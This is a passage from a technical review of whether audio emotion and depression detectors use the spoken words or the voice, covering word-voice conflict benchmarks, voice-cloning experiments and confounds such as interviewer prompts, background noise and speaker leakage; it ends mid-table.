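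Koduru and colleagues warn that the ratio is biased towards 1, because the dataset contains many different sentences but only seven styles. The 97.7% is therefore not the share of answers that the words determined. When they grouped the sentences into seven clusters to match the number of styles, the ratios fell to 78.7% for Qwen2-Audio, 31.8% for Chroma and 2.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The models stayed in the same order, but the words no longer appear to dominate Chroma's answers. The clusters are crude and may have hidden some effects of the wording.

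The researchers attribute the difference between the two Qwen models mainly to training. The models' encoders are nearly identical, but Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to generate speech, which encourages preserving vocal style, while Qwen2-Audio was trained only to produce text. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training because the models also differ in the component that connects the encoder to the language model.

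### Tests in which the words and voice disagree

When someone says "I am so happy" in a happy voice, a correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the words or the voice. Mismatched speech, in which the words suggest one emotion and the voice another, separates the two cues. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, created a set of such clips called EMIS. They had a language model write 104 angry, happy, sad or neutral sentences, and had three speech synthesisers say each one in all four emotional voices, producing 1,248 clips. Some of the emotional sentences named the emotion and others only implied it.

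The researchers instructed four audio-language models to judge tone of voice alone and ignore the meaning of the words. They tested an acoustic emotion classifier for comparison. The ranges below cover the three synthesisers.

| Model | Emotion named: answer matches voice | Emotion named: answer matches words | Emotion implied: answer matches voice | Emotion implied: answer matches words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
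| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96–97% | 25–30% | 89–92% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25–29% | 94–100% | 30–38% | 66–83% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 97–99% | 29–30% | 69–76% |
| SALMONN | 27–29% | 80–90% | 26–33% | 21–30% |
| Acoustic classifier | 48–53% | 27–31% | 46–53% | 31–33% |

The voice matched the words in a quarter of the clips, so a model that perfectly followed the words would still match the voice 25% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 did exactly this on one synthesiser's clips. Across all the answers, Cramér's V was 0.08 for the association with the voice and 0.65 for the association with the words. SALMONN followed the words only when they named the emotion, which suggests it relied on a few obvious terms.

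The synthetic voices made the task harder than real speech would have. Forty listeners identified the intended vocal emotion in 39% to 62% of the clips, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 71% of real recordings. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (2026) also reports that most synthesisers fail to convey emotions people can tell apart. However, the acoustic classifier identified the vocal emotion in about half of the same clips, so they contained usable information that the audio-language models missed.

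The LISTEN benchmark uses existing recordings rather than synthetic voices. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, wrote 7,939 multiple-choice questions covering neutral words in emotional voices, words and voices that express the same emotion, sarcastic speech from television, and sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs. They tested six models, five of which accept audio. For each model, they calculated a baseline, Σ p_i q_i, where p_i is how often the model chooses emotion i and q_i is how often that emotion is correct. This is the accuracy the model would get if its answers were shuffled at random among the questions.

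When speakers said neutral words in emotional voices, the models identified 17% to 35% of the emotions from audio alone, against baselines of 11% to 13%. Adding a transcript reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34% to 20%, possibly because the neutral text outweighed the voice, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 35% to 42%. The models also scored only 16% to 23% on sounds without words. Those errors can't come from attending to words over tone, so the models must also be weak at interpreting vocal emotion.

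The sarcastic clips provide some evidence that the voice does matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% from audio and 43% from audio with a transcript, well above its baselines of about 23%. It scored 32% from text alone, but the difference does not measure what the audio added, because the researchers scored the text-only answers against the emotion of the words and the other answers against the emotion the speaker meant. The models also labelled much of the sarcasm as "ridicule" or "frustration", regardless of the specific emotion.

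Both benchmarks select or construct unusual speech. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, instead measured how far words and voice diverge in ordinary emotion datasets. They used a dictionary to rate each clip's words for valence, arousal and dominance, used a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model to rate the audio, and calculated the distance between the two sets of ratings. A statistical model then converted the distance into a probability that the clip was mismatched. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had found that audio models of this kind take valence partly from words, so the score may miss some disagreements.

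In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-audio received each recording with its transcript. For each standard-deviation increase in the mismatch score, the odds of an error rose by 25% in scripted emotional sentences, 20% in online video monologues and 15% in television dialogue. These estimates adjust for the emotion, clip length and how typical the clip's ratings were.

Several of the study's other results cut against a simple story in which models just follow the words:

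- Mismatch went with fewer errors on sad clips in two datasets, roughly halving the odds in one of them, and with fewer errors on angry clips in two. These figures combine tests with and without audio, so they do not isolate the effect of the voice.
- Simple classifiers that learned from labelled word and voice ratings were more accurate on mismatched clips. Disagreement between the cues can be informative to a model that has learned what it means.
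- When given only transcripts of the scripted sentences, GPT-audio made fewer errors as mismatch increased, while a text-only model of similar accuracy showed no significant effect.
- Adding audio changed 34% to 38% of the answers of another model, GLM-4-Voice, without making them more accurate, so it was not ignoring the sound.

Jing and Laban conclude that the models have trouble reconciling the two cues, because if the models ignored the voice, mismatch would hurt their performance no more with audio than without it. The evidence comes mostly from the scripted sentences. In the other two datasets, adding audio did not significantly change the effect of mismatch. The effect of mismatch also disappeared in the television dialogue when the researchers calculated the score with a different audio model. They did not establish this effect in those two datasets for the other audio-language models.

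### Which depression detectors could use the words

A small network trained from scratch on spectrograms has much less access to word meaning than a fine-tuned encoder. Its input contains the words, but it has to learn to recognise speech sounds and words, and how those words relate to depression, from about 100 people with one label each. It might learn the sound of a few very common words, but it is more likely to learn something simpler, such as who is speaking.

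In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) found this weakness in emotion models. On the recordings of two fixed sentences, a network trained from scratch and a classifier using frozen wav2vec 2.0 features both scored about 85% when the same speakers appeared in training and testing. On new speakers, the network's accuracy fell to 37% and the classifier's to 71%. The comparison exaggerates the network's reliance on speakers, because its training data in the same-speaker test also included altered copies of test clips.

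Detectors that use a frozen encoder, such as those of Ravi and colleagues, are harder to judge. In the re-synthesis experiment, the model with frozen layers made almost no use of words, but its output layer was very simple and used only the end of the encoder. Huo and Dunbar's probes identified words from frozen middle layers, and the spoken-command classifiers also relied on frozen features. A detector that takes its features from the middle layers, or trains a more powerful network on top of the encoder, could use the words. Even a 3.84-second segment is usually long enough to contain several words.

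A fine-tuned encoder can adapt its layers to any words that predict the label, which makes it more likely to learn a sentiment shortcut. But its training data may limit what it learns. The podcast model was trained on 84 hours of speech with separate ratings for each clip, while a depression detector gets one questionnaire-based label per person. In DAIC-WOZ, the sentiment of any single utterance is only weakly related to that label.

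Audio-language models have the least to learn, because their language model already represents the sentiment of words that never occur in the training interviews. Giving the model a transcript as well, as Zhao and colleagues did, may increase the influence of the text. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash had to follow one source and ignore a text that contradicted it. It wrongly followed the text 1.6% of the time when both sources were written, and 16.6% of the time when the source it should have followed was audio.

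Access to the words does not prove that a detector relies on them, as one study of DAIC-WOZ shows. In *Why Pre-trained Models Fail*, Zhang, Ahmed and Epps (2025) argued that encoders work poorly for detecting depression because their features mix verbal content with vocal information. They trained new features to resemble the encoder's output but differ from a numerical summary of the transcript. On the development set, the average F1 score with WavLM rose from 0.65 to 0.76. The development interviews probably have the same link between sentiment and diagnosis as the training interviews, so removing verbal content should have lowered the score if the original detector had depended heavily on the words.

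That result is fragile. The development set has only 35 people, and 0.76 was the best score among five feature sizes, with the others scoring between 0.55 and 0.63. Labelling all 35 people as depressed would give an F1 score of 0.51 for the depressed class. The method also may not have removed all the verbal content. To determine how much a depression detector uses the words, researchers need to change the words or the voice and measure the effect on its decisions.

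## Testing whether a detector follows words or voice

Researchers can test whether an audio detector follows the words or the voice by comparing it with a text model, scoring it on speech of one sentiment at a time, or changing one cue while keeping the other the same. Each test leaves a different explanation open.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | What a score above chance shows |
|---|---|---|---|
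| Sentiment-only baseline | People and labels | The model gets sentiment instead of audio | Sentiment predicts the label |
| Scores within a sentiment class | Detector and recordings | Which utterances count | The detector uses more than broad sentiment |
| Same words, different voices | Text | Speaker | Something other than the words predicts the label |
| Same voice, different words | Speaker | Text | The detector uses something besides the original words |
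| Neutral re-synthesis | One neutral voice for everyone | Text | The detector can use the words |
| Probe | Detector's features | What the probe predicts from them | The features contain sentiment |

A simpler check is to swap the audio between participants and see whether the predictions change. The detector must take a transcript as a separate input, because with an audio-only detector, swapping the audio would swap the words too. *SIGMA* (2026) did this with a system that estimates depression severity from text, audio and video, and almost none of its predictions changed. The system's agreement with the true scores was 0.746 from text alone and 0.002 from audio alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

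### Comparing the detector with a text model

A sentiment-only baseline uses only the sentiment of each person's utterances, such as the shares that are positive, neutral and negative. Researchers train and test it on the same people as the detector. If it performs as well as the detector, sentiment alone could account for the detector's score. In DAIC-WOZ, differences in word use suggest this baseline would reach an AUC of about 0.65.

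Another baseline should use the whole transcript, since a detector might also respond to topics such as therapy. The choice of text model matters a great deal, because almost any audio detector will look good compared with a badly chosen one. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) applied 880 combinations of language model, prompt and scoring method to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75.

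*Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) shows how hard such comparisons are to interpret. On DAIC-WOZ, its best text classifier had an average recall of 56% across the two classes, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier using emotion ratings predicted from the audio reached 73%. Of those ratings, only valence clearly separated the groups in the training data. Audio models can infer valence partly from words, so the second classifier may have used verbal sentiment that the text classifier missed.

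A sentiment-only baseline with the same AUC as the detector does not prove that the detector relies on sentiment, because two models can have the same AUC while ranking different people highly. Suppose each model identifies 70 of 100 depressed people. Both will identify about 49 of the same people if their successes are unrelated, but close to 70 if they use the same cue. An overlap above 49 does not prove that they share a cue, because severe depression may be easier to detect from both the words and the voice. Researchers should therefore compare the two models' scores among people with similar questionnaire results.

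Individual cases show how text and audio can lead to different errors. *CBT-Audio* (2026) tested models that estimate patients' distress in recordings of therapy. One transcript did not show a patient's hesitation and near-tearful voice, so text-only models underestimated her distress. In other recordings, talk of sweating and worrying pushed text-based estimates too high, while audio-only models came closer because the delivery was lighter. For another patient, who was calm, the text-only models judged distress correctly and the audio models overestimated it.

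### Scoring one kind of sentiment at a time

Among utterances that all have the same sentiment, sentiment cannot help a detector rank depressed speakers above others. The overall AUC for single utterances is a weighted average over every combination of sentiment classes:

AUC = Σ p_i q_j A_ij

Here p_i is the share of depressed speakers' utterances in class i, q_j is the share of other speakers' utterances in class j, and A_ij is the chance that the detector gives the depressed speaker's utterance the higher score. With the DAIC-WOZ percentages, the two utterances have the same sentiment in 33% of pairs. A detector that used only the three sentiment classes would do no better than chance (0.5) on those pairs.

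To apply this to people, researchers can average each participant's scores over their positive utterances alone, calculate the AUC, and repeat for neutral and negative utterances. This keeps nearly everyone in all three comparisons. Dividing participants into cheerful, neutral and gloomy groups would leave about 5 depressed participants per group in the DAIC-WOZ test set. By a standard formula, an AUC of 0.70 based on 5 depressed people and 11 others has a 95% margin of error of about 0.30. With all 189 participants, scored by cross-validation, the margin would be about 0.09.

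Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because the classes contain different proportions of depressed speakers. Jing and Laban had a similar problem in general emotion recognition. Their matched and mismatched clips contained different mixes of emotions, so they repeated their comparison within each emotion.

A detector that relies on the sentiment of people's words should miss depressed people when they talk about cheerful things and wrongly flag healthy people when they talk about unhappy things. However, a detector that used only the voice could make the same errors, because people may also sound sadder when they describe something sad. A good score within each sentiment class does not prove that a detector uses the voice either, because the wording can still differ. For example, "I slept badly" and "I can't see the point of anything" are both negative, but a detector could
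 still use the difference in their words.

The closest published result appears to be in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026), which combined read speech with spontaneous speech on positive, neutral or negative topics. Positive and negative topics both helped detection more than neutral ones. With positive topics, the F1 score averaged 84.4% over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. However, the study grouped speech by assigned topic, not by the sentiment of what people said. It also used a separate model for each kind of topic, combined with the read speech, so it does not show how one detector handles all three kinds of speech. Li and colleagues, who measured the sentiment gap in DAIC-WOZ, did not report their detectors' scores by sentiment class.

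### Keeping the words the same

If everyone reads the same passage, word choice cannot separate the groups. *Evidence-Bounded Mental Health Reasoning from Heterogeneous Speech Protocols* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows conclusions about the voice from such recordings, but not about the speaker's history.

Polle, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Speech, Real Signal*, used this design at thymia, a British company with its own collection of clinical speech. Participants read a paragraph, answered a question about their mood and described their weekend. The researchers counted people as depressed if they scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 and reported an earlier diagnosis. For Japanese speakers, a simple classifier using frozen WavLM features had an AUC of 0.648 on the paragraph and 0.654 across all three tasks. The recordings therefore contained modestly useful information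 beyond the choice of words.

That information may not be about mood, because age, sex, reading fluency and the microphone also vary between people who read the same text. The result also isn't evidence of what a detector trained on interviews would do, because this classifier's training included read speech. To find out, researchers would have to run the interview detector unchanged on the read passage. Even if that detector relied on voice, it might do badly, because reading aloud leaves less room for the slow pace and long pauses of depressed speech.

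Speech synthesis can change how depressed a voice sounds while keeping the words and speaker the same. Li and colleagues checked their synthesiser by producing five versions of each of 940 test utterances, ranging from healthy to severely depressed. A detector that follows the voice would be expected to score such clips higher as the intended severity rises. The result would depend on the synthesiser's version of a depressed voice, in which silence increased with severity but average pitch hardly changed. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cautions that current voice conversion methods inevitably alter other acoustic properties.

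### Changing what the same person says

Researchers can also record the same people saying different things. *Zero-shot personalization of speech foundation models for depressed mood monitoring* (Gerczuk, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2023) followed 143 German speakers for two weeks. Three times a day, a phone app asked them to read aloud three questions about their mood, answer them, and record a positive thought three times. They then rated how depressed they felt from 0 to 10.

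The researchers used a fine-tuned wav2vec model to predict the mood ratings. For each speaker, they calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, then averaged the correlations across speakers. The average was 0.435 for the answers, 0.192 for the questions read aloud and 0.226 for the positive thoughts. Stable traits such as age and sex cannot produce these correlations by themselves, because each correlation is calculated within one speaker, across different times.

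Gerczuk and colleagues think the model used the words of the answers, which naturally reflect how people feel. The low result for reading could also come from its restricted timing. Positive thoughts are a better comparison than reading because people put them in their own words, yet the correlation was still about half that for the answers. But the voice may also have differed, since measures such as duration were less closely related to mood in the positive thoughts. The researchers suggest that thinking of something positive may briefly lift a person's mood.

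### The voice-cloning experiment

The most direct way to test whether a depression detector follows words or voice is to change the words while keeping each speaker's voice. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, tested a model they had built as the machine learning team at Kintsugi Mindful Wellness, a company that developed speech-based screening. They therefore had an interest in showing that the model worked from the voice. They have since released it, so other researchers can repeat the test.

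The training data came from 23,743 people across the United States, who recorded themselves on their own devices. They talked for one to three minutes about topics unrelated to mental health, such as a favourite holiday or sport, and completed the PHQ-9. The model deliberately uses the words people say, although the paper describes it as working "exclusively on the acoustic properties of the speech signal". One of its two encoders learned to reproduce from audio the numbers that a text model computes from the transcript. The team did this because privacy requirements ruled out transcribing users' speech.

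The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers randomly chose 590 recordings from their test set.
2. They used a speech synthesiser called Sesame TTS to clone the voice in each one.
3. Every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, in which the narrator describes the hardships he endured to prepare for a voyage. The researchers then repeated the process with a description of the government ministries in *1984*.
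4. They ran the detector on the clones and compared its scores with the original speakers' questionnaire results.

| Speech | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.79 | 70.3% |
| Clones reading *Frankenstein* | 0.69 | 61.9% |
| Clones reading *1984* | 0.67 | 61.8% |

The last column gives the value at the threshold where sensitivity (the share of depressed people the detector flags) equals specificity (the share of people without depression it does not flag).

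The relevant comparison is how far each AUC exceeds 0.5. Polle and colleagues call the ratio a preservation score:

P = (AUC on clones − 0.5) / (AUC on original speech − 0.5)

When everyone used the same words, the detector retained 66% of its above-chance AUC for *Frankenstein* (0.19/0.29) and 59% for *1984* (0.17/0.29).

Abramenko and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor the number of depressed people in the sample. If 40% of the recordings came from depressed people, each AUC would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 or 0.05. The clones' AUCs would still be clearly above chance, and the fall from 0.79 would be too large to explain by sampling error. But the surviving share could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, and the difference between the two passages would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

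Neither measure detects a change that affects all the clones equally. If the hardships in *Frankenstein* raised every clone's depression score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the sensitivity and specificity at the new threshold. A deployed screening tool has a fixed threshold, so the same rise would make it wrongly flag more people. Comparing each voice's scores on the two passages would reveal such a rise, but the paper does not report that comparison.

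### Why the result does not divide words from voice

The words and the voice overlap as evidence, so either can recover much of the detector's result without the other. This means the detector's accuracy can't be split into about 60% from the voice and 40% from the words. In the paper, a model that received only the transcripts had an AUC of 0.747 on the full test set, which is about 85% of the detector's above-chance AUC. Adding that to the 59% or 66% for the clones gives around 150%.

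Tests with cloned voices may also underestimate how much the detector gets from the voice. A synthesiser may replace a speaker's pauses and timing with its own, which would remove some of the signs of depression. Abramenko and colleagues add that their model had no training on synthetic speech or on people reading novels, so the unfamiliar sound and style may have lowered its scores.

The result could also overstate how much the detector responds to mood. A clone can preserve a speaker's apparent age and sex, as well as traces of the microphone and room. Any of these may be related to depression in the data, which would help the detector even if the clone kept no vocal sign of mood. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) notes that most depression detection studies have paid little attention to recording conditions.

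The experiment also lacks an important control, in which the clones repeat the speakers' original words. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the new words and how much from cloning. Polle and colleagues included that control when they tested eight cloning systems, though Sesame TTS was not among them. They cloned English speakers' voices from up to ten seconds of audio and retrained their classifier on the clones each time. The table gives the median share of above-chance AUC that remained after cloning.

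| Original speech and task | Clones repeat the original words | Clones read a fixed passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about mood: depression or anxiety | 95% | 66% |
| Paragraph read aloud: depression or anxiety | 89–90% | 89–90% |
| Public recordings: accent | 95% | 76% |

For the answers about mood, cloning alone removed 5% of the above-chance AUC, and changing the words removed another 29 percentage points. This suggests that even a simple classifier using frozen encoder features can learn from the words. Earlier experiments had left this uncertain.

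The 29-point drop probably exaggerates the effect of the words. Accent detection also fell by 19 points when the clones read new text, although a person's choice of words should reveal little about their accent. Polle and colleagues acknowledge that clones reproduce accents less faithfully when the text differs from the original recording, and other vocal traits may be affected in the same way. The fixed passage came from the paragraph, so clones made from recordings of it read nearly the same words in both conditions. The stable result for the paragraph therefore cannot show what happens to a voice when its words change, although Polle and colleagues take it as confirmation that the paragraph's signal comes from the voice.

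Their control also cannot correct the Kintsugi result. Retraining a classifier on clones lets it adapt to synthetic speech, so the test measures how much useful information the clones still contain. Abramenko and colleagues did not retrain their detector, so their result also depends on how well the detector works on synthetic speech.

### Removing the voice and probing the features

Neutral re-synthesis reverses the cloning experiment by having one neutral voice read every participant's transcript. The emotion model described earlier kept much of its ability to predict valence under this test. If a depression detector still scored above chance, that would show it can use the words, but not necessarily their sentiment, because transcripts also differ in topic, length and hesitations such as "um". To isolate sentiment, researchers could edit the transcripts to make remarks more positive or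 negative without changing the topic or length. A chance-level score on the re-synthesized speech would be harder to interpret, since the synthetic voice itself might have caused the errors.

Probes are easier to run, but a model can encode information it hardly uses, as Qwen2-Audio did with speaking style. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Across six audio-language models, answers followed the text in 78% of cases where it conflicted with vocal cues such as emotion or speaker identity. Yet in the model examined most closely, a probe could identify the speaker almost perfectly from what reached the language model. A detector could likewise encode information about sentiment without using it.

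Li and colleagues trained a representation of depressed speech to exclude verbal content, then tested it with a probe. The probe still recovered 21% of the variance in a set of features that represent that content, so the removal was incomplete. This result does not establish whether the remaining information concerns sentiment or affects the predictions.

Sentiment probes can also mislead because sentiment and diagnosis are correlated. Even a detector that used only the voice would give depressed people higher scores, and depressed people tend to speak more negatively. A probe could therefore predict sentiment from the detector's features just by picking out depressed speakers. Testing the probe separately among depressed and non-depressed people reduces this problem. Researchers can then remove the sentiment information from the features and see whether the detector's decisions change.

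### A minimum set of results

The following list is an original synthesis of these tests, not a published standard. A study that presents its detector as judging the voice should report at least:

1. What participants talked about or read, where the labels came from, and how much sentiment differed between depressed and non-depressed people.
2. The AUC and macro-F1 of the detector, a sentiment-only baseline and a strong transcript model on the same test participants, with confidence intervals based on resampling people rather than utterances.
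3. The correlation between the detector's scores and the sentiment baseline's scores, calculated separately for depressed and non-depressed people.
4. The AUC within positive, neutral and negative speech, with the rates of missed cases and false alarms at one fixed threshold.
5. The unchanged detector's AUC when everyone says the same words, preferably in real recordings. If the study uses clones, it should include clones that repeat the original words and at least two new passages, and report how much each person's score changes between passages.
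6. The AUC of a model that uses only age, sex and recording conditions.

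## Other cues that can be mistaken for mood in the voice

A detector that ignores the sentiment of people's words may still rely on cues other than mood in the voice. Recordings also contain the interviewer's questions, room and microphone noise, and the speaker's identity, any of which can be related to the diagnostic label.

Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to find the parts of each interview in E-DAIC, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ, with a lot of symptom talk and the parts with very little. Text models' estimated probability of depression was on average 0.42 higher when the same person was talking about symptoms. Audio models' estimates barely changed (−0.004), so these models were not responding to the topic. However, a model that responded to the speaker's sex or microphone would also give steady scores, because neither changes during an interview.

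### The interviewer's questions

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues first showed in *DAIC-WOZ* (2024) that the interviewer's prompts in these conversations can be used to predict the depression label. They trained text classifiers on either the participants' answers or Ellie's prompts. On the 35-person development set, a graph-based classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.85 from the answers and 0.88 from the prompts. Longformer, a language model for long documents, scored 0.72 and 0.84. Counting people as depressed only when both versions of the graph classifier did so raised the score to 0.90.

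Ellie's operator chooses from 191 prompts based on what the participant has just said. Ellie asks follow-up questions about a past diagnosis only if the participant reports one, so a model can infer the answer from the follow-up question even if it isn't given the answer. In one interview, the graph classifier relied on four such questions but not on "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", which Ellie can ask people in either group.

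The position of the questions is also a cue. The interviews follow a similar order, and most of the revealing prompts come in one stretch after the halfway point, when Ellie asks about past mental health problems. Longformer scored 0.84 using only the prompts from the second half, the same as with all of them, and 0.60 using only those from the first half.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* extended the comparison to E-DAIC and to ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus in which clinicians made the diagnoses. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

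| Corpus and test | Longformer: participant | Longformer: interviewer | Graph classifier: participant | Graph classifier: interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The development scores are inflated because the researchers used the same interviews to choose the best version of each model. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the prompts gave the graph classifier only a small advantage and Longformer none, so the shortcut helps less there than the score of 0.90 would imply.

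The ANDROIDS result may have another cause, since the interviewers were told to say very little. The interviewer transcripts for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC came from running speech recognition on the gaps between participants' turns. One E-DAIC transcript has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!", which is probably a transcription error. The classifiers may have learned partly from how the software handled pauses and noise.

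Both studies used text alone. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, consider a similar effect plausible in audio. Of the 66 DAIC-WOZ papers they assessed, 28 gave the model the interviewer's turns and another 17 did not make clear whether they had. Using timestamps to remove the interviewer's speech is not completely reliable. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) reports problems in the corpus, including audio out of step with the transcript and missing interviewer utterances.

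The replies of the interviewer, Ellie, are easy to confuse with the participant's sentiment because she says things like "that's great" after good news and "I'm sorry" after bad news. A model given audio that includes her replies could appear to respond to the participant's words. Researchers can check for this by training the same detector on Ellie's audio alone. They should also test it on participants' answers to questions that everyone received, because removing Ellie's voice still leaves the answers to her follow-up questions.

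### The room and the microphone

Depressed people tend to speak quietly, but a distant microphone also makes a voice sound quiet. If researchers record more of the depressed participants in one room or with one device, a model can predict the label from the background noise.

Researchers can test for this by removing the speech and checking whether a model still works. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) divided recordings from the Pitt corpus into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. Jouaiti and Ma, in *All I Hear is Noise*, cite its finding that a model could identify Alzheimer's disease from silence alone with nearly 100% accuracy.

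Jouaiti and Ma then tested five other clinical speech datasets, including 275 DAIC interviews. They trained the same type of classifier on the full recordings, on the stretches without speech, and on the first second of each recording, which contained no detectable speech in 84% of the interviews. They repeated the test after reducing background noise with software. The table gives weighted F1 scores for DAIC.

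| Features | Audio | Full recording | Silence | First second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 acoustic measures | Original | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6,373 acoustic measures | Noise reduced | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 88 acoustic measures | Original | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 88 acoustic measures | Noise reduced | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Original | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Noise reduced | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

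Silence was often about as predictive as the full recording, but neither was necessarily useful. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size, which rewards a model for favouring the larger class. Of the 275 participants, 66 (24%) count as depressed. A program that always answered "not depressed" would have an F1 score of 2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 66), or 0.864, for the larger class and 0 for the other. Its weighted F1 would be 0.76 × 0.864, or about 0.66.

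Eight of the 18 scores in the table are no higher than that. The best ones are not clearly higher either, because the test set had only about 55 people, which gives an accuracy of 75% a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The matching scores could mean that the classifiers detected something about the recording conditions, or that they learned almost nothing. AUC or macro-F1 would help tell these explanations apart.

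Silence can reveal where a recording was made. In a dataset of people who stutter, a classifier using only silence identified the recording site with a weighted F1 of 0.89. It is unclear whether the recording conditions in DAIC are related to depression.

If a model given only the silent parts of recordings clearly beat one that always gives the same answer, it could not be using sentiment, because it would have no words. A detector given the full recording could be using both sentiment and the cues in the silences. Researchers therefore need to compare the detector with a silence-only model on the same people, and to record which device and room they used for each participant.

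### Who is speaking

If some segments of a person's interview are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model can recognise the speaker and repeat the label it learned for them. Researchers call this speaker leakage.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test sets while keeping the amount of training data constant. They set aside 38 of the 189 participants and used half of their segments (714) as the test set. One training set contained 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. The other was the same size, but 714 of its segments came from the other half of the test speakers' interviews. The table gives each wav2vec 2.0 model's accuracy at detecting depression, and its accuracy at identifying the speaker when the sets shared speakers.

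| Model | Depression: new speakers | Depression: overlapping speakers | Speaker identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| Fine-tuned with adversarial training | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |

Guessing would identify the speaker 2.63% of the time. Another model in the study had an accuracy of 54.76% with both training sets, and its F1 score is exactly what it would get by giving every segment the same label. Doing that would therefore probably score about 55% on this test, only slightly below the fine-tuned model's 58.74% on new speakers.

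Adversarial training was meant to remove speaker identity from the features. A second classifier learns to identify the speaker from them, while the encoder learns to make that harder. This training reduced speaker identification accuracy to 67.25%, still far above chance, and did little to close the gap between familiar and new speakers.

Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, found the same problem with a simple classifier on frozen WavLM features. Letting the same speakers appear in both the training and test sets raised the F1 score for the depressed class from 0.481 to 0.747 on E-DAIC, and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA, a Chinese corpus. These increases may not come entirely from recognising voices, because the researchers cut the recordings into three-second segments that overlapped by half, so a random split could put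 some of the same audio in both sets.

Danylenko and Unold found leakage in at least 6 of the 66 papers they reviewed and could not rule it out in another 16. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues judged that 12 of 25 studies had leakage or were at high risk of it. Some of their evidence was indirect, such as suspiciously similar training and validation curves.

Speaker leakage can also hide a sentiment shortcut. Two halves of one interview share a voice, a microphone, the person's favourite words and recurring topics. If someone talks about losing a job in both halves, a model could match them by the words. Putting all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set prevents all of these matches. Researchers could find out which of these cues a leaking model used by testing it on the same person talking about a different topic, recorded on another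 day with another microphone.

Putting different people in the training and test sets does not prevent a model from using traits that many people share. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined the DAIC-WOZ training and development sets, in which 38.1% of women and 24.1% of men are labelled depressed. The rates are almost equal in the test set, yet one of the paper's detectors flagged women 2.6 times as often as men. That detector received each person's gender as an input, so the result does not show that it inferred gender from the audio. An audio-only model could probably infer gender from pitch, and scoring men and women separately would show how much this improved its overall results.

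The vocal measures that are easiest to reproduce may reflect who is speaking more than the speaker's mood. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word duration in DAIC-WOZ. The results from two halves of an interview agreed closely, with corrected correlations of 0.84 to 0.996. None of the four measures correlated with PHQ-8 scores more strongly than 0.044, and the data ruled out correlations of 0.16 or more. The study also found that, in daily video diaries by people who responded to the World Trade Center attacks, day-to-day changes in the same measures were almost unrelated to changes in symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with correlations no stronger than 0.04. An encoder's features could still contain signs of mood that these four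 measures miss.

### Which corpus a recording comes from

Clinical speech corpora are small, so researchers sometimes combine them. This creates another shortcut if the proportion of depressed people differs between corpora, because a model can detect which corpus a recording came from and predict depression more often for corpora where it is more common.

In *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) calculated how well this would work for five corpora with 590 speakers.

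| Corpus | Language and task | People | Depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
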